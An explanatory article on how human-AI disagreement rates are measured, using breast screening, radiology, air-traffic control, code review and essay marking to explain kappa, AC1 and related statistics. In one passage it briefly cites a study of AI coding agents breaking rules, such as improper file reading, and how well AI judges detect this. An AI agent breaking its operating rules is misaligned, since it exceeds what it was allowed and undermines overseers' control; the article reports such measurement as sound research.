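# Human-AI disagreement rates: how they are measured and what they reveal about team reliability

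## What counts as a disagreement between a person and an AI?

A human-AI disagreement rate is the share of cases on which a person and an AI system, judging the same material, give different answers. Anyone with both sets of answers can compute it without knowing which are right, so it is a convenient and tempting measure of how well the two work together. In British breast screening, for example, two readers examine every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Aberdeen, an AI system called Mia also analysed the scans, out of the readers' sight, and its result went to human reviewers only when it flagged a scan that the two readers had cleared. Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, had a routine mammogram in May 2023 and received a recall letter. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases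 cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, clinic staff told her that the AI had picked something up, and a consultant confirmed a small, Grade 2 tumour.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women in the same programme. Mia flagged 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. Reviewers re-examined those scans and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. The 1,345 cases leave out women whom the readers recalled and Mia did not flag. Mia flagged 14.6% of all the women and the readers recalled about 4.5%, which implies roughly 250 such women and an overall disagreement rate of around 15%.

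The disagreement rate depends on what counts as an answer. A cut-off sets how suspicious a scan must look before Mia flags it, and a stricter cut-off would change the rate even with the same software and readers. The rate also depends on whether answers are compared by woman or by breast. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) shows a mammogram on which an AI marked a harmless spot in the right breast and missed a tumour in the left, which a radiologist then found. Both readings called for a recall, which counts as agreement by woman but disagreement by breast.

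### Who sees what, and when

In Aberdeen, neither side's answer could influence the other's. This independent workflow gives the cleanest count of disagreements, but someone else has to settle the case when the answers differ. In Aberdeen, reviewers who could see what the AI had marked did this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a second person breaks the tie by judging the case afresh.

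In a person-first workflow, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's and may then change it, so disagreements can be counted at two points. An initial disagreement is a difference between the AI's answer and the person's first answer. A final disagreement, or override, is a difference that remains after the person has seen the AI's answer and decided. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a study of German breast screening, provides both numbers. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert pointed to the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Alerts appeared on 2,233 scans, which were the initial disagreements. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, leaving 1,156 final disagreements. The accepted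 alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

In a concurrent workflow the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. The person gives a single answer, and only a final disagreement can be on record. When the two match, nobody can tell whether the person would have said the same thing alone or gave way. (Names vary. The review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* uses "second-read" for the person-first workflow, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use "sequential".)

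One product can mix workflows. The German software also put a "normal" tag on scans it rated clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists saw that tag in their worklist before reading the scan. The workflow was concurrent for those scans and person-first for the highly suspicious ones, so a single disagreement rate over all the scans would combine two different quantities.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured how disagreement changes when people answer before seeing the AI's verdicts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists used the same AI to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start (the concurrent group), and eight answered first (the person-first group). Final answers differed from the AI's on 9% of findings in the concurrent group and 11% in the person-first group. The gap looks small partly because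 most findings were absent from most images, so there was little to disagree about. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists left it out of their diagnosis 29% of the time in the concurrent group and 35% in the person-first group.

The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers afterwards. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers and revised only about 5% of their initial disagreements, so their initial and final disagreement rates were within a percentage point of each other. In Germany, radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts. The tasks and tools were too different for a fair comparison, but the contrast is a reason not to infer the final rate from the initial one, or the reverse. The veterinary study was also small, with different people in each group. Its result fits anchoring, the well-known tendency for the first answer a person sees or gives to pull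 their later judgement towards it.

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice at the right times. In 20 of them, people answered first, and in four, they saw the AI's answer immediately; some experiments did both. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings, nobody makes a separate decision before seeing the AI's. Experimenters can therefore usually measure initial disagreement, but hospitals and offices often have no record of it.

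### Four outcomes, of which a count sees two

A disagreement can reveal a mistake only if there is a right answer, and confirming the mistake requires a way to find that answer. The best available way is called the reference standard. In *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) distinguish it from a "gold standard", which would be free of error. Reference standards vary considerably in quality. Sossavi and colleagues used laboratory examination of tissue to confirm cancers and two years of normal follow-up for everyone else. Fogliato and colleagues had no such test and used the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, who agreed with one another only weakly.

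Comparing the person's and the AI's answers with a reference standard gives four possible outcomes for each case. The shares below come from Berger and colleagues, who pooled ten datasets with two possible answers per case, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. They report the shares for the two outcomes in which the answers differ, and that the AI was right 77% of the time. Subtraction gives approximate shares for the other two outcomes.

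| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | Both right, answers agree: about 56% | Only the AI wrong, answers differ: 13% |
| Person wrong | Only the person wrong, answers differ: 21% | Both wrong, answers agree: about 10% |

A disagreement count adds together the 21% of cases in which only the AI was right and the 13% in which only the person was right, about a third of all cases. The total doesn't show which of them was right more often. All other cases count as agreement, including those in which both were wrong. Where a single right answer exists, a disagreement means at least one of them made an error, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. In these datasets, roughly 15% of the agreed answers were wrong.

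Joint errors are also hard to find later, because people rarely check cases on which the reader and the AI agree. In Aberdeen, both the readers and Mia passed the scans of some 9,000 women, who went home without further tests. A few of them may have a cancer that surfaces before their next screening. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three-year follow-up data that would show how many. They also lack these data for the 1,290 women whom Mia flagged but the reviewers, after a second look, did not recall.

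When a question has only two possible answers, a disagreement means that one side is right. With three or more, both sides can be wrong. For example, a dermatologist might call a skin lesion a harmless mole and an AI system might label it melanoma, when the biopsy shows basal cell carcinoma, a different cancer. Joint errors therefore count as agreement when both sides give the same wrong answer, and as disagreement when their wrong answers differ. A tie-breaker who must choose between mole and melanoma cannot reach the correct diagnosis. A discussion might, because a team can settle on an answer that neither side proposed, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) observe in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*.

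### Reliance, trust and team reliability

Reliance is whether the person follows the AI's answer. Schoeffer and colleagues separate the amount of reliance from its quality. The distinction matters because the same amount of reliance can lead to different team error rates. The team error rate is the share of final decisions that are wrong after any discussion or further review. Suppose an AI gives the right answer on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the person overrides it on 10, so the final disagreement rate is 10%. If those 10 are the AI's errors, every final decision is right and the team error rate is zero. If the AI was right on all 10, its own 10 errors also go through, so 20 final decisions are wrong and the team error rate is 20%.

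Matching answers are weak evidence of reliance because, as Raees and Papangelis stress, the person may already have held the same view. Researchers can tell whether the AI changed the person's answer only if they recorded an initial one.

Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole that builds up over time. It can differ from behaviour, so an override rate should not be treated as a trust score. Lee (2026) writes in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that people may report little trust in an AI but follow it anyway because they are short of time, or report a lot of trust but still ignore its advice on critical or ambiguous cases.

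Team reliability means the team's error rate and how steady that rate is across kinds of case. Ferrario and colleagues treat reliability as a property of a process that people repeat over many cases under fixed rules for consulting the AI, and one good or bad decision is little evidence of it. They also warn that a good average can hide failures in a subgroup. For example, a team that makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans has an error rate of 5%. If 18 of the errors fall among 900 ordinary scans and 32 among 100 of an unusual type, the team is wrong on 2% of the ordinary scans and 32% of the unusual ones.

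Stability over time also matters, since the AI, the equipment and the mix of cases all change. The Aberdeen programme paused changes to its mammography machines during the evaluation because earlier work had indicated that such changes might affect the AI's performance.

### Disputes in which nobody need be wrong

Some questions have no reference standard because there is no fact for one to establish. *First Impressions* (2026) *First Impressions*

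 is about one such matter, people's opinions of products. Participants read other users' reviews and an AI summary. Their ratings moved further in the summary's direction when they read it before the reviews than when they read it after, while the reviews had the same pull in either position. Nobody there was wrong about what they liked, yet order still changed how closely people's answers matched the AI's, much as it did with the X-rays of dogs.

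A person and an AI can share values and still disagree about what to do, so a disagreement does not necessarily reveal a clash of values, just as it does not necessarily reveal an error. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), one of the AI advisers gave reasons that matched a participant's own priorities but still recommended a different decision.

Many practical cases mix fact and value. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people and an AI predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Later events show whether those predictions were right, but not how high the risk must be before a judge should keep someone in prison. Similarly, in screening, a reader and an AI may give a faint shadow the same probability of being cancer and still disagree about recall because one applies a lower cut-off. Mia came with four cut-offs, each a different trade between missed cancers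 and false alarms. A biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer, but how many needless recalls a programme should accept for each tumour it finds early is a matter of judgement.

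## How is the rate of disagreement measured?

Several statistics compare a person's answers with an AI's without using the correct answers. Suppose a person and an AI independently read the same 1,000 scans. The person flags 50 as suspicious and the AI flags 60, including 30 that the person also flagged. The person alone therefore flags 20 scans, the AI alone flags 30, and neither flags the other 920. Their answers differ on 50 scans, so the disagreement rate is 5% and the raw agreement is 95%.

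Another 1,000 scans from the same clinic would give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends reporting such intervals. The worked examples in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) use "score" intervals, which remain reliable when a percentage is close to 0 or 100. For 50 disagreements in 1,000 scans, the score interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%. For no disagreements in 100 cases, it runs from 0 to 3.7%, so that result is compatible with an underlying rate of one disagreement in every 30 cases.

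These formulas assume that the cases are independent. In the study of dogs' X-rays, thousands of answers concerned the same 40 images. One blurry image could produce many disagreements, so an interval that treated the answers as independent would be far too narrow. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested chatbots on ten questions about each of 200 radiology reports. They modelled the chatbots' failures with a method that allows for correlation between answers about the same report.

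### Agreement on flagged and cleared scans

The 5% disagreement rate is low largely because there was little to disagree about on most of these scans. The AI flagged 30 of the 50 scans that the person flagged, a positive percent agreement of 60%. It cleared 920 of the 950 that the person cleared, a negative percent agreement of 96.8%. The two therefore agree much less about what to flag than about what to clear. The positive figure is less certain because it is based on only 50 scans, and its 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%.

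These calculations use the person as the comparator, which means the person's answers supply the denominators. If the AI is the comparator instead, positive agreement is 30 out of 60, or 50%, and negative agreement is 97.9%. Neither choice is more correct, so FDA asks researchers to state which calculation they made. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated the same way, but FDA reserves those terms for comparisons with a reference standard.

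De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend "specific agreement", a symmetrical measure that doesn't require choosing a comparator. For flagged scans, it is twice the number that both sides flagged, divided by the total number of flags. In the example that is 60 out of 110, so if one side flags a scan, there is a 55% chance that the other does too. The equivalent figure for cleared scans is 97%.

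### Cohen's kappa and rare conditions

Two readers who flagged scans at random would still agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side flags. In the example the person flags 5% of scans and the AI 6%. If their choices were unrelated, both would flag 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of scans and both would clear 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%. Expected agreement is therefore 89.6%. The observed 95% is 5.4 percentage points above that, out of a possible 10.4, so kappa is 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. (Researchers who have a reference standard can also compute kappa on whether each side was right or wrong, which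 gives error consistency.)

Now suppose the scans come from a clinic where about half the patients have something to flag. The person flags 500 scans and the AI flags 510, including 480 that they both flag. Once again, the person alone flags 20 and the AI alone flags 30.

| | Few scans flagged | About half flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by person / AI / both | 50 / 60 / 30 | 500 / 510 / 480 |
| Disagreement rate | 5% | 5% |
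| Agreement expected by chance | 89.6% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Positive percent agreement (person as comparator) | 60% | 96% |
| Negative percent agreement (person as comparator) | 96.8% | 94% |

Kappa also equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, which shows why the two values differ. When about half the scans are flagged, chance would produce disagreement on 50% of them, and the observed 5% is a tenth of that. When flags are rare, chance would produce disagreement on only 10.4%, and the same 5% is nearly half of that. Kappa is therefore lower when a condition is rare, even if the number of disagreements stays the same.

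Because of this effect, verbal labels for kappa can mislead. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.52 is "moderate" agreement and 0.90 is "almost perfect", though both clinics have 50 disputes per 1,000 scans. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) advise against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

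The other measures also change with the mix of cases. FDA gives an example of two tests whose performance stays the same among people with a condition and among people without it. When the share of people with the condition falls from 23% to 7%, the disagreement rate falls from 4.1% to 2.5%, which looks like an improvement. Positive percent agreement falls from 91% to 77%, which looks like a deterioration, and kappa, calculated from the same counts, falls from 0.87 to 0.81. A hospital that compares its disagreement rate with another hospital's therefore needs to know how common the condition is at each.

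### Should agreement be corrected for chance?

The case for a correction is clearest with an AI that never flags anything. In the first clinic, it would disagree with the person only on the 50 scans the person flagged. Its disagreement rate would be 5%, the same as that of the AI in the example, but its kappa would be 0. Accuracy has the same problem. If 5% of people have a disease, a test that comes back negative for everyone is right 95% of the time (Biswas, 2016, *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*). High agreement can even be unavoidable. Two readers who each flag 15% of cases can disagree on at most 30%, so they will agree on at least 70% even if they never flag the same case (Vach and Gerke, 2023, *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*).

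De Vet and colleagues object that doctors usually want to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis, whereas kappa relates agreement to the variety of cases in the sample. They illustrate this with two rheumatologists judging whether joint damage had progressed between pairs of X-rays, using made-up counts that mimic a real study. The rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 patients (83%) whether or not they know the order of the X-rays. Yet kappa is 0.45 when they know the order and 0.63 when they do not, because knowing the order makes them report progression in most patients, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

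The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks that a correction for chance is needed but that Cohen's is the wrong one. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008), he argues that only some answers involve guessing. A reader who clears an obviously normal scan isn't guessing, so it makes little sense to attribute nearly all the agreement on such scans to chance. His coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. Gwet assumes that when at least one reader guesses, the two agree half the time. He estimates how often guessing occurs from how evenly the answers are split, using 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of cases each reader flags, averaged over the two. Multiplying this by one half gives AC1's chance term, 2π(1 − π).

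In the first clinic π is 5.5%, the chance term is 10.4%, and AC1 is 0.94. In the second clinic the chance term is 50% and AC1 is 0.90. AC1 is slightly higher in the first clinic, where flags are rare, but kappa is much lower there.

Vach and Gerke regard this reversal as a flaw. They show that Gwet's chance term equals the *disagreement* that two independent readers with the same flagging rate would produce. In the first clinic, it is 10.4%, or 100% minus Cohen's 89.6%. They find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement, and they give an example in which two readers each flag 90% of cases and disagree on 20%, the most that their flagging rates allow. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

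In Gwet's main example, which has the same structure, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 have a trait and disagree about the other seven. That is 94.4% agreement, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd for raters who agree so often, but they never agree that anyone lacks the trait. If two readers instead both cleared 118 scans and each of the other seven was flagged by only one reader, a value near zero would fairly describe how well they agree on what to flag. The 94.4% figure already measures how often they give the same answer and needs no correction for that purpose.

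Researchers who compare people with AI judges, language models that grade the output of other AI systems, disagree about whether to use kappa when most labels fall in one category. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa because the researchers expected most ratings to be negative. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are lopsided. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible answers. PABAK then equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, or 0.90 in both clinics, so it adds no information to the raw rate. AC1 can also add little. When Shin and colleagues had an AI judge and three radiologists grade the same chatbot answers, raw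 agreement between the judge and each radiologist was 88.8% to 89.9%, and AC1 was 0.882 to 0.893.

The choice between raw agreement and kappa can change the impression a study gives. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best of 21 AI judges matched human verdicts on chatbot answers 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The gap is wider in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which examines rule-breaking by AI coding agents. Kappa between an AI judge and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation, even though raw agreement on those two was high. The paper attributes the negative values mainly to rarity. Because the violations were rare, a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa that low, but a negative kappa also means that the judge and the annotators flagged the same cases less often than chance would predict.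 High raw agreement in such data is not evidence that the judge can find the rare violations, and there may be too few of them to tell whether it can.

### Which side flags more

A disagreement rate combines cases that only the person flagged with cases that only the AI flagged, and these can have very different consequences. The FDA illustrates this with two new tests, A and B, each compared with an existing test on 572 people. Both new tests agree with the existing one on 552 people, or 96.5%. Test A misses 19 of the 59 people who are positive on the existing test and adds one positive of its own, so its positive percent agreement is 67.8%. Test B misses one of 41 and adds 19, so its positive percent agreement is 97.6%. Kappa is 0.78 for both tests, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

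If A and B were AI systems for breast screening and the existing test were a radiologist, A would clear about a third of the women the radiologist wanted to recall. B would support almost all of those recalls and propose 19 more. A hospital would worry about missed cancers with A and about unnecessary recalls with B. FDA therefore discourages using overall agreement, including kappa, as a stand-alone measure, and asks for positive and negative agreement together when there is no reference standard. In Aberdeen, the overall disagreement rate does not show that women flagged only by the AI outnumbered those recalled only by the readers by more than five to one.

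A small imbalance may be due to chance. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of disagreement and ignores the cases where both sides agree. Of the 1,000 scans, the AI alone flagged 30 and the person alone flagged 20, which gives a test statistic of (|30 − 20| − 1)² / 50 = 1.62. That is below 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the difference is not strong enough evidence that the AI flags more often in general.

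McNemar's test checks whether two tests flag cases equally often, but researchers sometimes misread it as a measure of agreement. In one of Biswas's examples, two tests disagree on all 37 cases, 19 in one direction and 18 in the other, and McNemar's test finds no significant difference because they flag almost equally often. In another, two tests agree on more than 99% of some 6,500 cases, but the difference is significant because 30 of the 35 disagreements are in the same direction.

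### Grades, groups of readers and numerical scores

When answers are ordered grades, some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose a person and an AI each grade 100 scans as low, medium or high risk, and each calls 40 low, 20 medium and 40 high. They disagree on 20 scans. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 whether those disagreements are all between neighbouring grades or all between low and high. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of the statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a two-grade gap counts twice as much as a one-grade gap, and kappa is 0.79 if all the disagreements are between neighbouring grades and 0.58 if all are between low and high. With quadratic weights, a two-grade gap counts four times as much, and the values are 0.88 and 0.50. Weighted kappa measures how much closer the grades are than chance would produce, but the result depends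 on how heavily the researcher chooses to penalise large gaps.

Cohen's kappa compares only two sets of answers. When there are more than two readers, or some have skipped cases, researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha, which works for categories, ordered grades and numbers. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement across all available answers. Because it measures the consistency of the whole group, a single alpha for three radiologists and an AI cannot show whether the AI is the one that differs from the rest. To find that out, researchers also need to compare the AI with each radiologist. Alpha has the same problem as kappa with rare answers, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares AI judges with one another, reports raw agreement alongside it.

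For numerical scores, such as the width of a lung nodule in millimetres, exact matches are rare and the size of the gap matters more. The intraclass correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from measurement error. Like kappa, it depends on the sample. De Vet and colleagues give the example of weighing scales with a typical error of 0.5 kg. The intraclass correlation is above 0.99 for adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, but 0.50 for newborns whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 kg.

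There are several versions of the intraclass correlation. Geijer and colleagues list four choices behind them:

- whether the same raters score every case;
- whether those raters stand for a wider population or only for themselves;
- whether the result concerns one rater's score or an average over several;
- whether raters must give the same numbers ("agreement") or only move up and down together ("consistency").

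The choice between agreement and consistency is especially important with an AI, which may have a constant bias. If an AI measures every nodule as 2 mm wider than a radiologist does, consistency and ordinary correlation are both perfect, but the mean difference shows the 2 mm bias. A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference for each case against the average of the two measurements, so a reader can see whether the gap grows with nodule size. Geijer and colleagues suggest this plot for two raters with continuous measurements, but only to describe the data at hand.

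### What a complete report contains

The most useful part of a report on yes-or-no answers is the four counts: 30 scans flagged by both, 20 by the person alone, 30 by the AI alone and 920 by neither. A reader can use them to calculate the raw rate, both percent agreements, kappa and AC1. The FDA recommends giving percent agreements as both fractions and percentages, with 95% confidence intervals. For the 1,000 scans, positive agreement is 30/50, or 60% (46% to 72%), with the person as comparator. A report that includes a weighted kappa should also state the weights, and one that includes an intraclass correlation should state which version was used.

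The counts mean little without a description of how they were produced. A report should give the AI's cut-off, the unit counted (patients or images), and whether the reader answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. It should also describe the readers' experience and how the researchers chose the cases, since a set with extra cancers will produce different figures from ordinary screening. The FDA also asks for results by site and relevant patient group, which can show whether disagreements cluster in one hospital or one kind of patient.

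Finally, the report should account for every case, including those without a definite answer. Suppose the AI had returned "uncertain" on 40 more scans, and the person had cleared all of them. Leaving them out keeps the disagreement rate at 5%. Counting "uncertain" as clear gives 50 disagreements in 1,040 scans, or 4.8%, and counting it as a flag gives 90, or 8.7%. The FDA warns against discarding such results and suggests calculating the figures both ways.

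## How much disagreement is normal?

Whether a human-AI disagreement rate is reassuring or worrying depends on how often people disagree with each other on the same cases. Suppose a radiologist and an AI differ on 5% of scans. If the radiologist and a colleague differ on 8% of the same scans, the AI disagrees with the radiologist less often than the colleague does. If the two radiologists differ on only 1%, the AI disagrees five times as often as the colleague.

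People also disagree with their own earlier judgements, which limits how low their rate of disagreement with an AI can be expected to fall. Suppose a radiologist has a usual answer for every scan but departs from it at random on 5% of readings. If she reads the scans twice, her two sets of answers will differ on 9.5% of them (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), because a slip can occur in either reading. An AI that always gave her usual answer would still differ from her on 5%. No AI working independently could be expected to disagree with her less often, so a rate near zero would be a reason to check whether she had seen the AI's answers first.

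### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that tested whether air-traffic controllers would disagree with their own earlier decisions. In a simulator, each of 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland steered aircraft that were on course to pass too close to each other, and the researchers recorded the solutions. Later that month, the controllers worked through the same scenarios with advice they believed came from software. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution, and half was a colleague's solution, which was different but also safe. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the exit points so that nobody would recognise a scenario.

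The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections among the 256 replays, or 23.8%. If these controllers had rejected a quarter of the advice from real software, they would have accepted it about as often as their own solutions.

Possible reasons for the rejections include inconsistency and a dislike of advice from machines. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) tried to separate the two by having 14 Swedish controllers and trainees each solve the same conflict four times without advice. Eleven were consistent about whether the aircraft they steered passed in front of the other one or behind it, and three split evenly between the two. Consistency was much lower for specific manoeuvres,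 with only three regularly turning the same aircraft to the right. Controllers' measured consistency therefore depends on how finely the researcher defines an answer. The same is true of agreement between an AI and a radiologist, who may match when results are compared for each woman but differ when they are compared for each breast.

The researchers tested for a dislike of machines by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from a person and some from software. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 solutions, so there was almost no variation to explain. In questionnaires, they slightly preferred the human source, although the solutions were the same. Westin and colleagues conclude that inconsistency could account for the original rejections, but their samples are too small to rule out a bias against software.

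The Shannon results also show why a baseline has to come from similar working conditions. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy traffic and 57.0% in quiet traffic. If an AI's disagreement rate came from busy shifts and the human baseline came from quiet ones, the difference between them would partly reflect the traffic.

### Code that the projects had already accepted

In software projects, work that people have already approved provides another kind of baseline. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automated tests that check whether an AI's code solves them. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter its code, may still object to code that passes these tests. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR measured how often they do.

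Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 written by human programmers. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any change came from. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, even though their projects had already accepted all of them.

METR treated that 68% as the highest score an AI could reasonably reach and divided every approval rate by it, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automated test scores needed no correction because all the human-written changes passed. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the approval rate averaged 35 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24 points below after it, so the human baseline accounts for nearly a third of the original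 gap.

Dividing by 68% is a rough correction because it assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code and never approve bad code. If they approved 10% of bad changes, an approval rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the changes were good, rather than 50%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% score interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the same example between 43% and 63%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

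The study also doesn't compare AI with people on equal terms. The human programmers could usually revise their work after reviewers commented on it, whereas the AI had one attempt. The maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised code that was already in their project. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate applies to AI from 2025 and earlier.

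Some of the rejected AI changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others fell short on style or project standards, about which maintainers can reasonably disagree. Such differences seem to matter, since maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, yet approved only 68% of them. When many cases are borderline, a yes-or-no decision turns small differences of opinion into outright disagreements.

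### Thresholds in essay marking

Examiners have dealt with this problem for longer than most, because two people often give the same essay different marks. For years ETS, the American company behind the GRE admissions exam, paired a human marker with a computer program. The essay received the average of their two scores unless they were far apart, in which case a second person marked it. Guidelines that ETS researchers published in 2012 required a program to reach a weighted kappa of about 0.70 with human markers and to fall no more than 0.10 short of the kappa between two humans.

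The two conditions catch different failures. If two people reach an agreement of 0.85 with each other, a program that reaches 0.70 with them passes the fixed threshold but is a worse match than a second person. If two people reach only 0.50, a program that also reaches 0.50 is as good a match as a colleague, but the fixed threshold stops it from passing just because the people agree so little.

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* applies similar measures to current AI. The project, led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, collected 761 psychology essays from three British universities. Three AI models marked each essay out of 100, and the researchers compared a weighted average of the three marks with the official mark and its degree band (First, Upper Second and so on).

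| University | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

All three kappas are below ETS's threshold of 0.70, although ETS wrote that rule for short essays on set topics, and these essays came from 87 different assignments. The kappa at Cambridge was close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers, and it was lower at the other two universities. These results may slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose the best instructions for each model and then included those essays in the final figures.

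Disagreement looks worse when measured by the share of essays given the same band than by the gap in marks. Most degree bands are ten marks wide, so a five-mark difference can easily put an essay in a different band. The average gap was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but band agreement differed by ten percentage points. As with the cut-off in breast screening, the disagreement rate depends partly on where the boundaries are set.

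The AI models also pulled marks towards the middle. They gave several marks fewer than the human to an essay the human had marked at 75, and several more to one marked at 50. Some of this would happen with any second marker. If human marks contain random error, some of the essays with the highest marks were lucky, and another person would tend to mark those lower. But chance can't explain the whole pattern, because a second person's marks should be about as spread out as the first person's. The spread of the AI marks was only 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. The AI models therefore seem to give fewer very high or very low marks than a person would. This can make an AI look generous in a weak year group and harsh in a strong one. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on another study,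 in which the AI marks were higher overall than the human marks.

When the models marked 100 essays again over five days, they gave identical marks 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. That consistency rules out random slips as the main source of their disagreement with people, but the marks could still be wrong, because a model can repeat a bias towards the middle just as consistently. Members of the project's advisory board wanted large gaps between the AI and human marks to trigger further human review, much as ETS sent disputed essays to another marker.

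### An AI that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Some AI systems agree with human experts more than the experts agree with each other. Redpine, a Swedish company that gives AI models access to scientific papers, used an AI judge to test its own product. The judge checked whether answers to medical questions stated, contradicted or failed to address the facts that a good answer needed. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) compared the judge's verdicts on 154 such facts with those of three experts. The average kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert, and 0.48 between two experts.

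Random slips alone could produce this result, so it doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts. Like the radiologist's two readings, the answers of two experts who think alike but sometimes slip will differ more from each other than from those of an AI that always gives their usual answers. The AI is more consistent, but its answers are right only if the experts' shared view is right.

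An AI can agree with two experts more often than they agree with each other and still be less accurate than either of them. Suppose a textbook rule gives the right answer on 64 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI always follows it. The experts follow it too, except that each recognises 12 of the 36 exceptions and answers those correctly. They have only four of these exceptions in common. Each expert is right on 76 cases and the AI on 64, but the experts agree with each other on 84 cases while the AI agrees with each of them on 88. The experts disagree when one recognises an exception that the other misses, and the AI recognises none of the exceptions.

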